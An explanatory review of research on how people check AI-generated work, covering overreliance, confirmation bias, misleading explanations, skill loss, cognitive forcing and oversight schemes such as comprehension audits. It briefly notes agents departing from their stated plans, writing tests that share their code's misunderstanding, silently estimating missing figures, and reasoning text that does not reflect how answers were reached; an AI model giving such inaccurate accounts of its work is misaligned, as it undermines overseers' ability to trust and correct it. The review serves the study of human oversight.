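Longer reports take more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a reader who knows that half of all reports contain two false claims and the rest contain none. To be 80% sure that a report has no false claims, she must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find them all true. An AI system can write the extra 70 claims in seconds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of producing work will keep falling faster than the cost of verifying it, until some checks are possible but no longer worth paying for. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, reviewing everything is worthwhile for tasks like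 copying details from documents, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, but not for judgements that take almost as much effort to check as to make.

### Not checking at all

Making people approve each step doesn't guarantee that they check it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps researchers write literature reviews. The system stops at three points until the researcher approves its work, but a single confirmation is enough. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 users (35%) rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Users who expected it to save more time tended to trust it more.

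These ratings measure users' attitudes, and nobody recorded whether the users skipped any checks. Some may have meant that they needed no checks beyond the three approvals. About 70% also said they would like more chances to intervene. Still, attitudes seem to affect checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.43). Those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

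Experienced users often decide how much to check by something like the cost rule. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The developers rarely watched the agents at work, perhaps because they gave the agents small tasks.

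Some people don't notice that they have stopped checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several realised they had been careless only when something visibly went wrong. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. An error that is harder to see, such as a wrong constant for sulphide, would not have had the same effect.

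### Looking at the wrong thing

People who do check often look at something easier to judge than the work itself. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that its code was correct. They also skimmed summaries for anything odd. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and if it wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both the tests and the code.

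Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people on programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. For example, running a program to see whether it finishes will not reveal that it charges children the adult price. Some people saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

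In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it, which repeating the arithmetic would not have revealed. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

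The researchers then designed a display that listed the requirements of each task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The paper gives averages, but only one set of counts fits them:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
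| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence in the wrong answers accepted, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people recognised wrong answers faster but caught no more of them, and they were more confident in the ones they missed. With either display, learning that someone had approved an answer only about doubled the odds that it was right. Most people checked the parts with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a row of green check marks, some of them wrong, added to the false confidence. The results show no sign that the new display helped people catch errors, though a study of 12 people can't rule out a modest benefit.

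### Confirming what one already believes

A person can spend a long time checking an answer and still end up more convinced of a mistake. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question came with an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which the freelancers knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without AI.

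GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, so on average they would have done as well by accepting every answer. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. In a later group, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. But most explanations of a wrong answer contain many true statements. The ecologist could confirm that sulphide harms seagrass, that her bays are muddy and that the dredging rules changed in the year stated. All of this would also be true if two hot summers had killed the meadows. She would learn more by asking what she would expect to see if heat were to blame, such as dieback in warm bays that nobody dredged.

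Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. The list did not help, and in the first group of participants it slightly reduced accuracy. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a non-expert.

Ten other people answered the questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 freelancers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any freelancer, while two others did worse than almost everyone. The group is tiny, but the pattern suggests that seeing an answer first moves both good and bad researchers towards the AI system's accuracy.

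In another of the experiments, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers, as in debate, did better when the chatbot was wrong, but the overall improvement was not significant.

### Approving what one cannot follow

People who can't follow the work at all tend to look for signs that somebody did it carefully. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had gone through every line and thought the code "looked legit", but he could not have recognised many of the mistakes an expert would catch. Expertise of the wrong kind may not help either, as with the biomedical researchers who could not tell altered images from genuine ones.

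Many AI products show users a chain of thought, the text that a model generates before its answer, or a summary of it. This text does not always reflect how the model reached the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text's orderly steps make the system look like a thinker, and that people will defer to the system if they also believe it knows more than they do. The paper recommends that companies stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers.

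That paper reports no experiment, but earlier results partly support its argument. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information and knew that the AI system lacked it. They agreed with the system 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 81.3% to 81.7% when they also saw its reasoning. Short and long reasoning raised agreement by about the same amount. The effect is small, but reading a page of the system's reasoning could make the ecologist less likely to use what she knows about the stormy survey year.

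The content of an explanation also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. The share was 41.9% for people who saw the model's reasoning, 43.6% for those who saw a summary, and lowest for those who saw points for and against the answer. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the experiment contained, so they are useful only for comparing the kinds of explanation.

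### Whether people improve on the AI system

When a person checks an AI system's work, the result is seldom better than what the better of the two would produce alone. In 2024 three researchers combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images.

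Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although few of the experiments tested AI alone. The experiments cover many tasks besides checking, and their results vary widely. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, but even finding no errors in 30 papers would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

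People sometimes trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions, so its help did not improve their average performance. A checker who is less accurate than the system should rarely overrule it, unless she has information it lacks.

Knowledge of that kind may explain some of the successes. In a 2022 experiment, people using a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This works only as long as people know things the system doesn't, and it doesn't require them to be able to catch the system's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, though other features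 of those experiments may explain the correlation.

### Does using AI erode the skill to check?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: operators of an automated plant have to take over when it fails, but they get little practice because it normally runs itself. People who check AI systems may face the same problem.

There is growing evidence that people can lose skills when they use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were not much faster on average, understood the library less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills a checker needs. Doctors may be affected too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started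 using AI in some colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they detected precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced it. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may explain the drop.

However, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed moves going back to 1950 and found that professional Go players have improved since programs began to beat them. The fact-checkers in the experiments by Jain and colleagues also became more accurate at working without help as they practised on AI-written sentences. Shen and Tamkin themselves found that some ways of using AI preserved learning, as long as people stayed mentally engaged.

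These results are compatible. Go players study with AI but have to play without it, and each game tests what they have learned. People seem to lose skills, or never acquire them, when AI does the part that would have given them practice. The ecologist has no skill in chemistry to lose, but her knowledge of seagrass is more at risk, and the seagrass is the one part of the analysis that she can check better than anyone else involved. Interpreting some of her own surveys each year before she sees an AI system's interpretation would help her keep that knowledge.

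### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing measures require people to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) quotes a similar result, that when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they "preferred and trusted the least". A company that chooses its design by user ratings may therefore drop the one that helps people catch the most errors.

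Committing to an answer first is only a partial defence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI system's suggestion and could then change their minds. They switched 48% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and 34% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong. A written first answer still preserves the disagreement, so the ecologist could go back to it later or show it to a geochemist.

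Showing uncertainty can help as well. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who used an AI system to answer medical questions. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. This helps only if the system expresses uncertainty when its answers are likely to be wrong. Access to sources may also help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the sources barely support the claim, according to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

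Islam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, more demanding approval steps where an error would do the most harm. For example, a researcher might have to open a cited paper and confirm a particular claim in it, instead of clicking once. Such a step makes sense only if the extra errors it catches are worth the extra time, so people would probably click through it if it were required everywhere.

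### Oversight procedures

Organisations can also stop relying on one person's diligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an organisation assign specific people to monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. An overseer must be able to recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. Otherwise she is responsible for harm she can't prevent, and others will wrongly believe that somebody is in control.

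Gaube and colleagues propose a framework with three layers of oversight, but they do not measure how many errors it would catch. In a coastal agency that receives a weekly AI-written seagrass report, a scientist could review each report and reject or correct it. A second person could look at errors across many reports, perhaps planting some to measure how many the scientist misses, and change the system or the procedure. A compliance officer could make sure the agency meets its legal obligations.

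*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and must supervise it while it works. That is a demanding requirement, given how rarely the developers in the interviews did so.

Accountability may encourage people to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify information and showed less automation bias. In terms of the cost rule, accountability puts more of the loss on the checker, but it doesn't make her better at finding errors. Even if the ecologist bore the whole loss of 5,000 dollars, her reading of the chemistry would be worth only 25 dollars, and she would do better to pay a geochemist.

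### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people at companies that develop advanced AI understand what AI has produced for them. AI now writes most of the code at these companies. They quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it and question the team responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer for them. For every important aspect of the work, at least one team member must be able to explain the design, what it does and why the team made its decisions. The auditors are checking whether the team understood the work when approving it, so they allow little time to prepare. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work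 until somebody understands it.

Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance, so sampling is better at revealing a general decline than at finding one badly understood project.

The audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes further development depend on such a test. A team could also pass by clearly explaining an analysis that uses the wrong constant. But people who have to explain each step without help are more likely to find one they can't justify.

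The ecologist could ask a colleague to question her in this way before she publishes. She would answer well about the surveys and badly about the sulphide, as she would expect. If a geochemist and an economist joined her, the most useful questions would be about the step from the dredging rules to the sulphide, which none of their fields covers alone.
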